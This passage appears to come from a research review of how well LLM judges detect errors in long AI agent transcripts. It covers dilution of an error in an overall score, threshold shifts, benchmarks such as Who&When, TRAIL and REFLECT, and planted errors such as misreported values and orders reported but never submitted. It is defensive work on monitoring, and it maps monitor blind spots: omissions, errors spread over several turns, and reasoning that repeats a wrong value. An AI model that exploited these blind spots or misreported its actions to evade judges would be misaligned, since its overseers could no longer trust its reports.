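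Finding a passage is much easier when the model knows what to look for. *TimeStampEval* (2025) gave a model passages from transcripts of the US House and Senate and asked it to locate them. Across 1,800 questions, it was right 99% of the time in the first third of a transcript, 95.4% in the middle third and 97.0% in the last. A judge that misses far more than 4.6% of errors in the middle third of similar transcripts probably has trouble with something besides locating text.

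A test question that mentions "step 44" gives the judge the location, so a correct answer is weak evidence of what the judge would have noticed by itself. The judge still has to search the log to answer a question like "How much did the agent refund for the headphones?"

Another test is to cut the log just after the error. If the judge then finds the refund, the text that followed must have contributed to the miss. This cut also shortens the log, so a separate run should remove the same amount of text from before the error instead. If only the first cut helps, the miss probably depended on the error's distance from the end of the log. If both help equally, total length is the more likely cause.

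A well-planned grid of text lengths and error positions already includes the combinations that cutting a longer text would produce. Cutting a 16,000-token text just after an error at 50% depth leaves 8,000 tokens with the error at 100%, and removing the first half instead leaves 8,000 tokens with the error at 0%. *Bug in the Code Stack* tests all three combinations. However, it assembled new code and drew a new bug for each trial, so its results don't show how detection of the same bug changes when the text around it changes.

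Shortening a transcript can also remove evidence the judge needs. If step 8 of the refund log contradicts step 4 and the experimenter cuts step 4, a judge may do worse on the shortened log even though it has less to read. Cutting only padding best isolates the effect of length.

Zhang and colleagues tried the reverse, adding a second copy of the maths problem. With a copy at the end of an 8,000-token input, all nine models scored within four percentage points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. A second copy in the middle raised Kimi k2.5's accuracy from 40% to 92% but left Qwen2.5 7B's at 4%. Apparently, making the problem more prominent was enough to help Kimi, while Qwen needed it close to the end. Zhang and colleagues caution that a copy at the end makes the problem more recent, more prominent and repeated all at once.

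#### The error is diluted in an overall score

A judge may detect the wrong refund and still give the log a high score because everything else is correct. Suppose it averages its marks for the steps, giving 10 for each sound step and 2 for the refund. The eight-step log gets 9.0 and the 80-step log gets 9.9. If the judge rounds to whole marks, the longer log gets 10, the same as its clean parent.

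On the main *Long-form RewardBench* tasks, GPT-4o scored 60.9% when it chose the best answer directly and 41.1% when it marked each answer separately. Huang and colleagues explain that generative models often give several answers the same mark, which counts as a mistake. In describing the needle test, they do not say which method GPT-4o used. If it marked each answer separately, some of its apparent misses in long answers could be ties.

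Asking the judge directly whether the refund was correct would reveal dilution. If it says the refund was wrong but still gives the padded log a perfect mark, it has found the error but given it too little weight. The experimenter should also ask this question about the clean parent, because the question itself may prompt false alarms. Mohammadi's step-checking 14B judge raised none, although its logs were short.

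*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how irrelevant text affects judges that check answers against source documents. Placing the true source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by only two to five percentage points, and keeping only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall. These judges could therefore ignore most of the irrelevant material. But the extra text was in the evidence, not in the work they had to assess, and a judge of agent logs cannot safely skip the steps that look routine.

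#### The threshold for flagging shifts

A judge might recognise the refund equally well in both logs but demand stronger evidence before flagging the longer one. For example, it may have learned that long logs usually contain some untidy steps. A simple model of this gives each log a level of suspicion. Clean logs have an average of 0, faulty logs have an average of d, and both vary normally with a standard deviation of 1. The judge flags a log if its suspicion exceeds a threshold c. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

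recall = Φ(d − c) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−c).

d measures how well the judge separates faulty logs from clean ones, and c measures its caution. The table shows two ways recall could fall by the same amount.

| Situation | d | c | Recall | False-alarm rate | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short log | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 0.68 |
| Long log, more cautious judge | 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 0.62 |
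| Long log, poorer separation | 1.5 | 1 | 69% | 16% | 0.53 |

Recall alone cannot distinguish the last two rows. Paired discrimination falls in both, although in the second row the judge has become only more cautious. Clean logs of the same length reveal the difference, and an experimenter can recover the judge's ability from the two rates as

d = Φ⁻¹(recall) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate).

An experimenter would need about 180 clean logs at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop in false alarms from 16% to 7%. If the judge almost never flags a clean log of either length, the false-alarm rate is already too low for the test to detect a drop. The experimenter can then have the judge estimate the probability that each log contains an error, and check whether faulty logs still rank above clean ones.

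Neither of the published grids described above can test this explanation, because the bug test has no clean code and the needle test always includes one faulty answer. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), which studies models that check maths solutions step by step, distinguishes between accepting a faulty solution, rejecting a correct one, and noticing that a solution is faulty but blaming the wrong step. If a grid recorded these mistakes separately, greater caution would show up as judges accepting more faulty logs and rejecting fewer correct ones.

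#### Other oddities compete with the error

Longer logs contain more things a judge could reasonably object to. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the faulty steps in 50 failed agent runs. They found 381, or 7.6 per run, although each run had only one critical error, and longer runs contained more faulty steps. A judge that must name a single error may pick one of the non-critical ones, which lowers localisation accuracy even if detection does not fall.

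The experimenter can test this by asking the judge to list every problem it sees. If the wrong refund appears in the list but not as the main error, the judge found it and ranked something else higher. The experimenter can also compare two padded logs of the same length, one with only routine work around the refund and one that also includes a few harmless oddities, such as a slow reply from a tool or an unusually curt message. If the judge misses the refund more often in the second log, length cannot be the reason.

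Results in Zhang and colleagues' test differed between solved, unsolved and unrelated padding, which fits this explanation because the models often gave the answer to a neighbouring problem. This is only indirect evidence, since the models' task was to find and answer a question rather than to find mistakes, as a judge must.

Competing flags can also lower a score even when the judge recognises errors equally well. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in Chinese financial documents. The best F1 score was 58% on stock research reports, which are some of the shortest documents, and below 10% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest. The documents differ in subject, difficulty and frequency of errors as well as length. The main set has roughly one planted error per 1,000 words, while a set of 24 very long documents has one per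 20,000.

Suppose a judge finds 80% of the errors and raises one false alarm per 2,000 words in any document. In a 4,000-word report with four errors, it would make about 3.2 correct flags and two false ones, for an F1 of about 70%. In a 70,000-word prospectus with 3.5 errors, it would make 2.8 correct flags and 35 false ones, and its F1 would fall to about 14% even though its detection and false-alarm rates were the same. False alarms matter in this study because GPT-4o found 79% of the simplest errors, but only 39% of its flags for such errors were correct.

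#### The judge gives no usable verdict

Some apparent misses occur only because the judge did not produce a valid answer. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked four open models to choose the better of two responses to a question about a long text. They tested 150 items in each of seven length ranges, up to 128,000 tokens, and did not vary position. Most of the models did well on texts under 1,000 tokens, but all four fell below 50% at 4,000.

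The researchers describe this as no better than random choice. But guessing between two responses should give about 50%, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on one task at 128,000 tokens. An inability to tell the responses apart would not explain that score. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that judges often did not follow the required answer format in long inputs, or gave a verdict that contradicted their own explanation. In the second case, the judge may have identified the better response and then named the other one. An experimenter should therefore count invalid and contradictory answers at each length before trying to explain why the judge missed the error.

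## Do judges also do worse on transcripts that are long by nature?

Agents' logs can be far longer than the inputs in most controlled tests. The bug test stopped at 16,000 tokens and the test on long answers at 8,000. The logs in *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) average 287,000 tokens for web research and 617,000 for fixing software. Studies of such logs compare how well judges do on short and long ones. The lengths are realistic, and most of the errors are natural.

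When transcripts are long by nature, researchers can't control what else changes with length. Longer transcripts tend to record harder tasks and contain more errors, and people find it harder to agree on where the run went wrong. Any of these differences could lower a judge's score.

### Accuracy falls as logs get longer

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and their logs have 5 to 130 steps.

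Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the agent responsible and the decisive step, and they marked 15 to 30% of their labels as uncertain. They discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, then checked each other's work. The labelling took 84 hours, or almost half an hour per log.

When GPT-4o read a whole log at once, without being given the correct answer, it named the decisive step in 13.5% of the short logs and 3.5% of the Magentic-One logs. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the Magentic-One logs into five groups by length. Accuracy declined with length and was close to zero in logs of 93 to 130 steps, whether GPT-4o read them whole, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the error. But each group has only about 12 logs, so even a score of zero is compatible with a true accuracy of up to 24%.

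Those scores are now out of date. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the right step in 47% of the short logs and 28% of the Magentic-One logs. The table lists all seven sets of failed runs from that experiment in order of length, with the accuracy of seven newer models that were given each log in full.

| Set of failed runs | Number of runs | Average steps | Average accuracy of the seven models | Best model |
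|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-built teams | 126 | 8.7 | 40% | 47% |
| General questions (GAIA) | 49 | 28.7 | 30% | 35% |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 400 | 29.3 | 46% | 53% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 58 | 51.6 | 18% | 28% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 50 | 51.8 | 22% | 32% |
| Household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld) | 100 | 60.0 | 13% | 19% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 86 | 119.7 | 14% | 17% |

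Judges tended to do worse on the sets with longer logs, but there were exceptions. The customer-service runs and the general questions have almost the same average length, yet accuracy on them differs by 16 percentage points. The software runs are twice as long as the household tasks but were no harder to judge.

In TRAIL, the judge has to find every error in a log, not just the decisive one. Four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight models, had a location accuracy of 55% on web research logs and 24% on the longer software logs. Across logs, length and location accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.51, where −1 would mean accuracy always fell as length rose. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend matters more than the scores.

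In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 465 research questions to agents built from three models and two software frameworks, for a total of 2,790 runs. They divided each run's log into segments with a single purpose, such as searching for a source or comparing candidate answers. Two language models proposed faulty segments, and two experts checked the proposals against the log and could add others.

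Of the 2,790 runs, 1,890 contained at least one error. Wang and colleagues chose 1,000 of these for a test called TELBench, in which the average log has 12 segments. They split it into 600 easy cases and 400 hard ones, which tend to be longer. The table shows results for judges that read the whole log without further help, first on the easy cases and then on the hard ones.

| Judge | Faulty segments that the judge flagged | Flags that were correct | First faulty segment found |
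|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% → 23% | 43% → 53% | 21.5% → 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% → 23% | 39% → 45% | 20.5% → 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% → 13% | 30% → 39% | 15.7% → 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 23% → 11% | 34% → 39% | 16.0% → 1.8% |

All four judges found the first faulty segment less than half as often in the hard cases. A judge loses credit on this measure if it raises even one false alarm before the first real error, and a longer log usually gives it more chances to do so.

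### Longer logs record different tasks

The gap between TELBench's two halves can't be attributed to length, because Wang and colleagues also put logs in the hard half when the errors were subtle or when the agent did a lot of harmless exploring that could distract the judge. Judges would probably do worse on such logs at any length. When the researchers instead grouped the logs by number of segments, scores again fell as the number rose, but the groups still contained different questions and errors.

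The data would allow a better comparison, between long and short runs of the same question, because each question has six runs. That would hold the question constant, but not the agent. Of the two agent frameworks, MiroFlow generally produced longer logs than OAgent, and they also made different kinds of mistakes.

The same problem affects TRAIL. A team of agents running on o3-mini did the web research, while a single agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the software tasks. Deshpande and colleagues also gave the software agent extra instructions, such as limits on output length, partly to provoke more errors. The longer logs come from the software agent, so they differ from the shorter ones in model and task as well as length, and some of their errors are not entirely natural. If the correlation between length and accuracy combines both sets, it also reflects these differences.

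Some logs were also too long for some judges' context windows. The longest in TRAIL has 7.5 million tokens, several times what most of the tested models could take in. Three of the eight models have no score for the software logs for this reason. Missing an error because the model never received that part of the log is different from overlooking it.

### Guessing gets harder too

Random guessing finds the decisive step in 19.1% of the short Who&When logs and 4.2% of the longer Magentic-One logs. GPT-4o did worse on both, at 13.5% and 3.5%. Because it showed no ability to find the decisive step even in the short logs, its drop in accuracy is poor evidence that length made it a worse judge.

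The newer models do much better than guessing, so their scores are more informative. A simple correction for guessing is

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − guess rate) / (1 − guess rate).

This gives the share of logs in which the judge finds the answer without guessing, assuming it guesses in all the others. For the seven models in *TRAJDEBUG*, average accuracy on Who&When drops from 40% to 26% on the short logs and from 18% to 14% on the long ones. The gap shrinks by about half, but the judges still do worse on the long logs.

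Random guesses score higher when near misses count as correct. Given whole Magentic-One logs, GPT-4o named the exact step in 4% of cases and came within five steps of it in 43%. The 43% is weak evidence that it found the right part of the log, because up to 11 steps count as correct and a random guess could therefore score up to about 46%. The true figure for guessing is lower, because some errors lie near the start or end of a log, where fewer steps fall within the range.

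Random guessing is also a weak baseline when errors tend to occur in the same places. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confound in this kind of test, and reports each method's gain over a baseline that uses position alone. Such a baseline is important for Who&When because its errors tend to come early. AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for the task, has beaten larger general models on Who&When. So has *StepFinder* (2026), which deliberately gives more weight to early steps. These gains may come partly from learning where the labels usually are, which would help little on logs with late errors.

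*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found a related weakness in benchmarks with planted errors. In each benchmark it examined, a simple predictor that never compared steps could match or beat GPT-4.1. On some, the predictor needed only a step's position or text.

### Longer logs contain more errors

The extra errors in longer logs can lower a judge's score when it has to name the decisive one. Many of these errors have no lasting effect. In the 50 runs annotated for *TRAJDEBUG*, the agents later repaired 205 of the 331 non-critical errors, and 104 persisted to the end of the run. The agents never repaired the other 22, which did no harm. One was a miscount of search results that no later decision used.

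TELBench avoids this difficulty because its labels cover every faulty segment. On the hard cases, the share of faulty segments that judges flagged was 9 to 11 percentage points lower, but the share of their flags that were correct was 6 to 10 points higher. Judges may flag segments more cautiously in longer or less obvious logs. Or the hard logs may contain more faulty segments, which would make any flag more likely to be correct. The test has no error-free logs that could help decide between these explanations.

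Wang and colleagues also tested DRIFT, a procedure in which a model first lists the claims that the agent relied on and then looks for evidence for each. With DRIFT, GPT-5.4 flagged 63% of the faulty segments in easy cases, up from 34%, and 36% in hard cases, up from 23%. It therefore seems that GPT-5.4 originally missed many segments because it didn't check claims, and that this explains more of the misses in easy cases than in hard ones. DRIFT hardly helped GPT-5.4 find where the trouble began in hard cases, raising its score only from 5% to 7%.

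Natural logs without errors are hard to find. In Wang and colleagues' full collection, 37% of the runs that ended with a correct answer still contained a faulty segment, so a correct answer is not enough to make a run an error-free control. In TRAIL, only four of the 148 logs have no marked error, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

### Labels are less certain on longer logs

*TRAJDEBUG* has unusually direct evidence about label quality, because three people labelled every run in its own two sets. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.91 for the customer-service runs and 0.67 for the software runs, which are four times as long. At least two annotators chose the same step in 98% of the customer-service runs and 92% of the software runs.

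Poor labels lower a judge's measured accuracy, since a judge that finds the true error gets no credit when the label is wrong. But they are unlikely to explain most of the difference between these two sets. The average score on the customer-service runs was 46%. If a judge would score the same on the software runs with perfect labels, it would still score about 31% if a third of those labels were wrong, whereas the seven models averaged 14%.

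For TRAIL, the agreement between annotators is less clear. Reviewers rechecked 63 of the logs and changed the labels on between 5 and 6% of the segments, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement. But the reviewers started from existing labels, and may have accepted some that they wouldn't have chosen independently. Most segments also contain no error, so if all the changes were to faulty segments, the reviewers would have relabeled nearly a fifth of those.

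TELBench's labels could even hide some of the effect of length. The experts who labeled the errors started from ones that language models had proposed. In a long log, the experts may have relied more on those proposals and overlooked errors that models tend to miss. The test would then leave out some of the errors hardest for a model to find.

### Natural logs and controlled tests compared

Judges tend to find fewer errors as the text gets longer, in both the natural logs and the controlled tests. It helps to have both kinds of study, because their weaknesses differ. In the bug test, the program chose the bugs at random, so difficulty cannot explain the decline. The natural logs contain no artificial filler, so filler cannot be the cause there. But the natural logs are much weaker evidence of the effect's size. GPT-4o lost only eight percentage points in the bug test but scored close to zero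 on the longest Who&When logs. It also did worse than guessing on the short logs, so the difficulty of the task explains its poor scores better than length does.

*ObjexMT* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite trend when it asked six models to name the hidden aim of users trying to get harmful answers from a chatbot. Average accuracy rose from 33% on the shortest quarter of the dialogues to 81% on the longest. But the longest quarter starts at 4,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens, so these dialogues would count as short in almost any test of agent logs. More text can also give more clues to a user's aim, whereas padding adds no evidence about an error. The dialogues come from three sources, and average accuracy ranged from 24% to 81% across them, so the trend may mostly reflect which source supplied the longer dialogues. Across individual dialogues, the correlation between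 length and accuracy was slightly negative (−0.15).

The findings on position are less consistent. Many models in the controlled tests did worst when the error or the relevant passage was near the middle, while *TrajAudit* found that judges of coding agents did worst on errors in the first fifth of a run. Difficulty could explain this difference, because the early errors that agents fail to repair may be the hardest to notice.

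Where errors occur also depends on the kind of work. The critical errors in *TRAJDEBUG*'s customer-service and software runs often come in the middle or later, after the agent has gathered information, unlike the decisive errors in Who&When. In the research runs that Wang and colleagues collected, 3% of search segments were faulty, compared with 61% of segments where the agent chose between candidate answers and 52% of those where it wrote the final answer. A judge that did better on late errors in such logs might therefore be better at recognising bad decisions than bad searches, regardless of their position.

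## Which kinds of planted error do judges miss?

The kind of error can affect detection more than the length of the surrounding text, as it did for GPT-4o in the Python code test.

Some of the difficulty depends on where the evidence lies. A judge can recognise some errors from the faulty step alone, and others only by comparing that step with a distant one. Errors also differ in whether they change the outcome, such as the amount of money a customer gets back. The refund log could contain any combination:

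| | The customer still gets $68.00 | The customer gets a different amount |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in one step | The agent sends the warehouse a garbled message in step 6 | The agent works out 15% of $80 as $8 in step 4 and refunds $72.00 |
| Visible only by comparing steps | The agent skips the returns policy in step 3 but happens to refund the right amount | The agent refunds $80.00 in step 4, ignoring the fee in step 3 |

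A program that checks only the refund amount would catch both errors in the right-hand column and neither in the left-hand column. A judge that reads the whole log could catch all four, although the skipped policy leaves no faulty text to detect.

### One edited passage in a research agent's work

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 judges on many kinds of error. The agents in its benchmark, REFLECT, search the web and write long reports with citations. Each of the 472 items pairs an original with a copy that contains one planted error. The error is in the agent's reasoning in 140 pairs, its tool use in 132 and its final report in 200.

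A language model made each edit in one place and left the rest of the text unchanged. Two annotators with graduate-level expertise checked that the copy contained the intended error, that the original did not, and that the edit had added no other serious error. They agreed closely (kappa 0.86). The originals may contain other errors, because the researchers only required the edited place to be free of the planted type. Both versions share those errors, so comparing them is fair, but the benchmark has no clean transcripts for measuring false alarms.

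The edits differ a lot in what a judge needs to recognise them:

- In a report on differential equations, "admits" becomes "admit". The mistake is visible in the sentence itself.
- In a report on investment, two citation numbers swap places. The judge has to check which source supports which sentence.
- In a search for dark matter results, the agent returns to an experiment it has already covered instead of looking for a second one. The judge has to compare the new search with earlier ones.
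- In a plan for a report on ageing mice, the agent leaves out the strongest findings it has retrieved. The judge has to notice that they are missing.

In the main test, each judge marked the two versions separately on several criteria, and Wang and colleagues averaged the marks. A judge was right about a pair only if the original's average was strictly higher, so a tie counted as a miss. This means that 50% is not the chance level. A judge that can't tell the versions apart has an expected accuracy of

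(1 − share of ties) / 2.

If a judge gives the original and faulty versions the same mark in 60% of pairs and guesses in the rest, it will score about 20%. Qwen3 32B scored 0% on the reasoning errors, most likely because nearly all its marks were ties. The published accuracies don't separate ties from pairs in which the judge preferred the faulty version, so they don't show how far a judge was from guessing.

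gpt-oss-120B had the best overall score on reasoning errors (45.7%), and GPT-5.3-Codex had the best on tool-use errors (54.5%) and report errors (47.5%). The table gives results by kind of error, and its last column shows the highest score any judge achieved on each kind. The top judge varies by row.

| Planted error | Pairs | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Best of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: sums up results without seeing what is missing | 40 | 40% | 15% | 58% |
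| Reasoning: repeats earlier searches | 29 | 41% | 21% | 48% |
| Reasoning: invents or leaves out evidence | 71 | 34% | 21% | 38% |
| Tools: chooses the wrong tool | 11 | 91% | 82% | 91% |
| Tools: drops a constraint, uses a wrong value or gets irrelevant results | 67 | 55% | 49% | 60% |
| Tools: makes a claim that the sources don't support | 54 | 37% | 52% | 52% |
| Report: covers the question incompletely or drifts off topic | 58 | 40% | 29% | 43% |
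| Report: contains false claims, wrong citations or too little evidence | 83 | 34% | 37% | 52% |
| Report: is badly written | 30 | 37% | 27% | 50% |
| Report: is incoherent | 29 | 48% | 48% | 66% |

GPT-5.4 gave the faulty version a lower mark in 10 of the 11 pairs with a wrong tool, but in only 20 of the 54 with an unsupported claim. Eleven pairs is a small sample, but the 95% intervals (62% to 98% and 25% to 50%) don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A judge can spot a wrong tool by comparing the call with what the agent needed at that moment, whereas spotting an unsupported claim requires finding the right source in the log and checking the claim against it.

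This explanation fits the report errors less well. Bad writing is visible in the sentence itself, yet GPT-5.4 did about as badly on it as on false claims and wrong citations. The reason may be severity, since a judge that notices "admit" and still gives a long report the same mark has made a reasonable decision, but REFLECT counts it as a miss. The low scores therefore mix errors the judge did not see with errors it considered minor.

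The kind of error planted also affects which judge scores higher. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53% on tool-use errors and 19% on reasoning errors, while gpt-oss-120B scored 27% and 46%. An experiment that planted only one of these kinds could therefore rank either model first, depending on which kind it used.

### Marking each step separately

Wang and colleagues also had four judges mark single steps instead of whole logs. Each judge read the log up to the point of the edit, then marked the next step on relevance, quality and contribution. On process errors, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 37.1% with whole logs to 55.7% with single steps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. When the judges gave one overall mark instead of using separate criteria, GPT-5.4 gained more from single steps (33.5 percentage points) and Gemini gained about the same (30.7).

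The researchers attribute this to dilution, since one bad step affects its own mark far more than the mark for a long log. The result is some of the best evidence that dilution contributes to misses, but the two procedures also differ in other ways. A judge given the edited step doesn't have to search for the error. Separate marks may also produce fewer ties, which would raise a judge's score even if it recognised no more errors. If a judge were guessing, a drop in ties from 60% to 20% would double its accuracy from 20% to 40%. If ties were rare, 55.7% would be only slightly better than guessing.

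An experimenter could isolate dilution by giving the judge the whole log twice, once asking for an overall mark and once for a mark on every step, so that the judge has to search for the error both times. Reporting the share of ties would show how much of any gain came from the scoring rule.

Marking whole transcripts worked better for two kinds of error, shallow reflection and topical misalignment. In one example of shallow reflection, the agent originally noted that its first search was too broad and listed better search terms, but the edited note only restated the task. The edited note reads well on its own, and its weakness is easier to see within the whole search. In an example of topical misalignment, a report on what drives Ethiopian universities to adopt digital technology drifts towards the design of learning software. The passage is still about digital education, so a judge that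 reads it alone may not notice that it no longer answers the question.

Judges caught repeated searches more easily when they checked one step at a time. Recognising a repeat requires knowing about the earlier searches, and the step-by-step judge had those in its input. An error that spans several steps is therefore not necessarily hard for a step-by-step judge to catch, as long as its input includes the earlier steps.

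### Skipped checks and misreported values

In her November 2026 study, Ghafouri compared three ways of finding 416 planted errors in the work of medical agents. The benchmark's grader compares answers with a reference and checks the orders the agent submits. Her rule-based checker also examines the steps before an order, without using the reference answers. The third method is a majority vote of six judges that read the full transcript, including the agent's reasoning.

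| Planted error | Number | Final answer unchanged | Grader | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
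| Value misreported | 60 | 0% | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never submitted | 60 | 72% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong clinical code | 60 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 416 | | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader, the checker and the judges missed different kinds of error, which the totals don't show. The grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check, because it never examines what the agent looked up before placing an order. The checker missed every wrong code. The judges together missed 56 errors, 39 of which were misreported values. At least one method caught each error, and the checker and the judges together found 97%.

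A misreported value is an answer or reasoning that contradicts the patient's record. Both numbers are in the judge's input, so missing information can't explain the misses. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning lowered their paired discrimination on these errors by 0.18. If the reasoning repeats the wrong value, it may make the answer look consistent. Similarly, some judges accepted a wrong answer to a maths problem more readily when the same number appeared in the working.

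All the misreported values changed the final answer. As a result, judges that read the full transcript did worse on errors that changed the answer (Δ = 0.59) than on errors that left it unchanged (Δ = 0.81). Excluding the misreported values raises the first figure to about 0.77. For judges that can read the steps, whether an error changes the answer is a poor predictor of how hard it is to find.

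Judges seemed to find the most dangerous errors more easily, but this may be because nine of the 12 errors in that group were overdoses, which most judges detect well. The exception was MedGemma 27B, a model with medical training, which missed four of the nine. The judges' majority vote missed 18 errors that could cause harm requiring treatment or worse, and all 18 were misreported values.

The average judge's 95% recall for skipped laboratory checks also overstates how well it detects them. Its paired discrimination on these runs was at most 0.74, so it must have flagged at least a fifth of the clean parent runs.

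Ghafouri then applied the grader and the checker to the agents' unmodified runs. Of the 587 runs that the grader accepted, the checker flagged nine (1.5%). In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had not retrieved the laboratory result that would have justified the decision. Across all 1,260 runs, including those that the grader rejected, 25% broke at least one of the checker's rules. The most common problems were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders, and actions that the agent reported but never submitted. The grader therefore misses errors in unmodified runs too, though few of the runs it accepts in this benchmark contain one. The tasks are short, with at most eight rounds of tool use, so the study doesn't show how these rates change with length.

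### When the error is something missing

The judges usually flagged a skipped check, which is one kind of omission. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that judges did far worse on another kind, a fact missing from a medical note. Their judges read a medical consultation and a note that an AI system might write about it. In 293 pairs, the researchers removed a fact from a correct note, and in 202 they added or altered one.

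A judge's score is the share of comparisons in which it rated the faulty note below the clean one, with a tie counting as half. A judge that gives every note the same rating scores 0.5, but would score 0 under REFLECT's rule. Eight versions of the judge, with different instructions and answer formats, scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

All eight used the same GPT-family model with reasoning turned off, which may have made omissions harder to detect. But the gap remained when Fox and colleagues repeated two of the eight with a Gemini model that did reason. Most of the omissions also came from a newer set of notes than the other errors did. Counting only omissions made by a single method widened the gap slightly, so the mixture of old and new notes probably didn't cause it.

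The researchers suggest that omissions are hard for a judge to detect because there is no text to point at. To test this, they had a model list the facts established in the consultation and then check the note for each one. This judge flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean ones, compared with 8.3% and 6.5% for the best of the eight original judges that gave scores. Telling the judge what to look for clearly helped, but it still missed about three quarters of the notes with omissions.

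This may also explain why the skipped laboratory checks were easier for judges to catch. An order for potassium, for example, should follow a potassium test, so a judge who sees the order knows to look for the test. A consultation contains dozens of facts, and a good note can leave some of them out, so the judge can't tell from the note which missing fact matters. In the refund log, skipping the returns policy is more like skipping a laboratory check, because the refund depends on the policy. If the agent instead forgot to pass on the customer's request to leave the parcel with a neighbour, the judge might find no hint in the rest of the log that anything was missing.

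The best of the eight judges also did worse when a fact appeared twice in the note and the researchers removed only one mention. It scored 0.53, compared with 0.69 when they removed every mention. Such partial omissions are probably less serious, but they complicate experiments that delete a single step from a long log. If the information survives elsewhere, the judge may miss the deletion because it relied on the remaining copy.

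### Errors that span several turns

Some errors are mismatches between turns that each look fine on their own. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, looked for naturally occurring errors of this kind in a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated test conversations with five to nine customer turns, and human reviewers read them in full.

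In one batch, the company's automated check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that the reviewers confirmed (22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, although the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues report that detection fell as the amount of conversation needed to recognise an error grew:

| Error | What a reader has to compare | Detection by the judge |
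|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic, or reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
| Wrong price or total | One turn and the contents of the cart | Low |
| Item in the cart that the customer didn't order | Several turns | Low |
| Order placed without confirmation, or confirmation ignored | Several turns | Very low |
| Agent still tries to hand over to staff after the customer says never mind | The whole conversation | Almost none |
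| Agent loses track of which proposal the customer is accepting | The whole conversation | Almost none |

In one conversation, a customer asked for the total, asked two questions about caffeine and coffee strength, and then told the agent to confirm the order. A judge has to go back three turns to check whether the agent confirmed the right order at the right price.

The table gives the researchers' own grades, not measured rates. Most of the misses probably had little to do with the judge's ability to recognise errors. The judge scores a conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and can note a suspected bug, but the pass/fail check doesn't use these scores or notes. It fails a conversation only if the agent stops responding or breaks a fixed rule.

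The judge wrote such a note for 125 of 220 conversations, and none of those 125 failed the check. According to a keyword search, 114 of the notes described a problem with confirmations or the cart. The judge had no suitable category for these problems, so it recorded 113 of them under brand voice. The judge therefore mentioned confirmation errors, which the table lists as "very low", more often than any other kind.

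Many of the judge's notes could be false alarms, however. Two people independently read 80 of the test conversations, and one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. At least one of them flagged 16 (20%), whereas the judge wrote notes for 57% of its 220 conversations. The samples may differ, and both readers missed some defects, which could explain part of the gap. The judge's recall and false-alarm rate are unknown because its 220 conversations have no verified labels.

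The conversation numbers suggest that the batch of 100 includes the smaller batch. If so, the two problems caught in the smaller batch did not come from failed conversations, because none of the 100 failed. They may have come from a separate record of low scores. The study is good evidence that an automated check can miss serious errors even when its judge has noticed something, but weak evidence that judges find errors harder to recognise when they span more turns. An experimenter could test the second claim by planting a wrong price and a forgotten confirmation in the same conversations and scoring the judge's own findings.

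Other results also suggest that distance is only one source of difficulty. Mohammadi's step-checking judge found every unauthorised refund but missed most of the invented promises in the agent's final reply. In the dialogues by Tang and colleagues, judges had much more trouble detecting missing clarifications than fabricated answers, although an ambiguous question and the reply to it are in the same turn. Doubtful labels may account for some of that difficulty. In *AgentProcessBench*, the natural errors that judges overlooked included small factual mistakes in long messages and repeated attempts at an action that had already failed.

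### What a curve from one kind of error measures

A curve of detection against length or depth describes only the kinds of error that the experimenter planted. If there are several kinds, recall at depth d is

recall(d) = Σ share of errors of kind k at depth d × recall for kind k at depth d.

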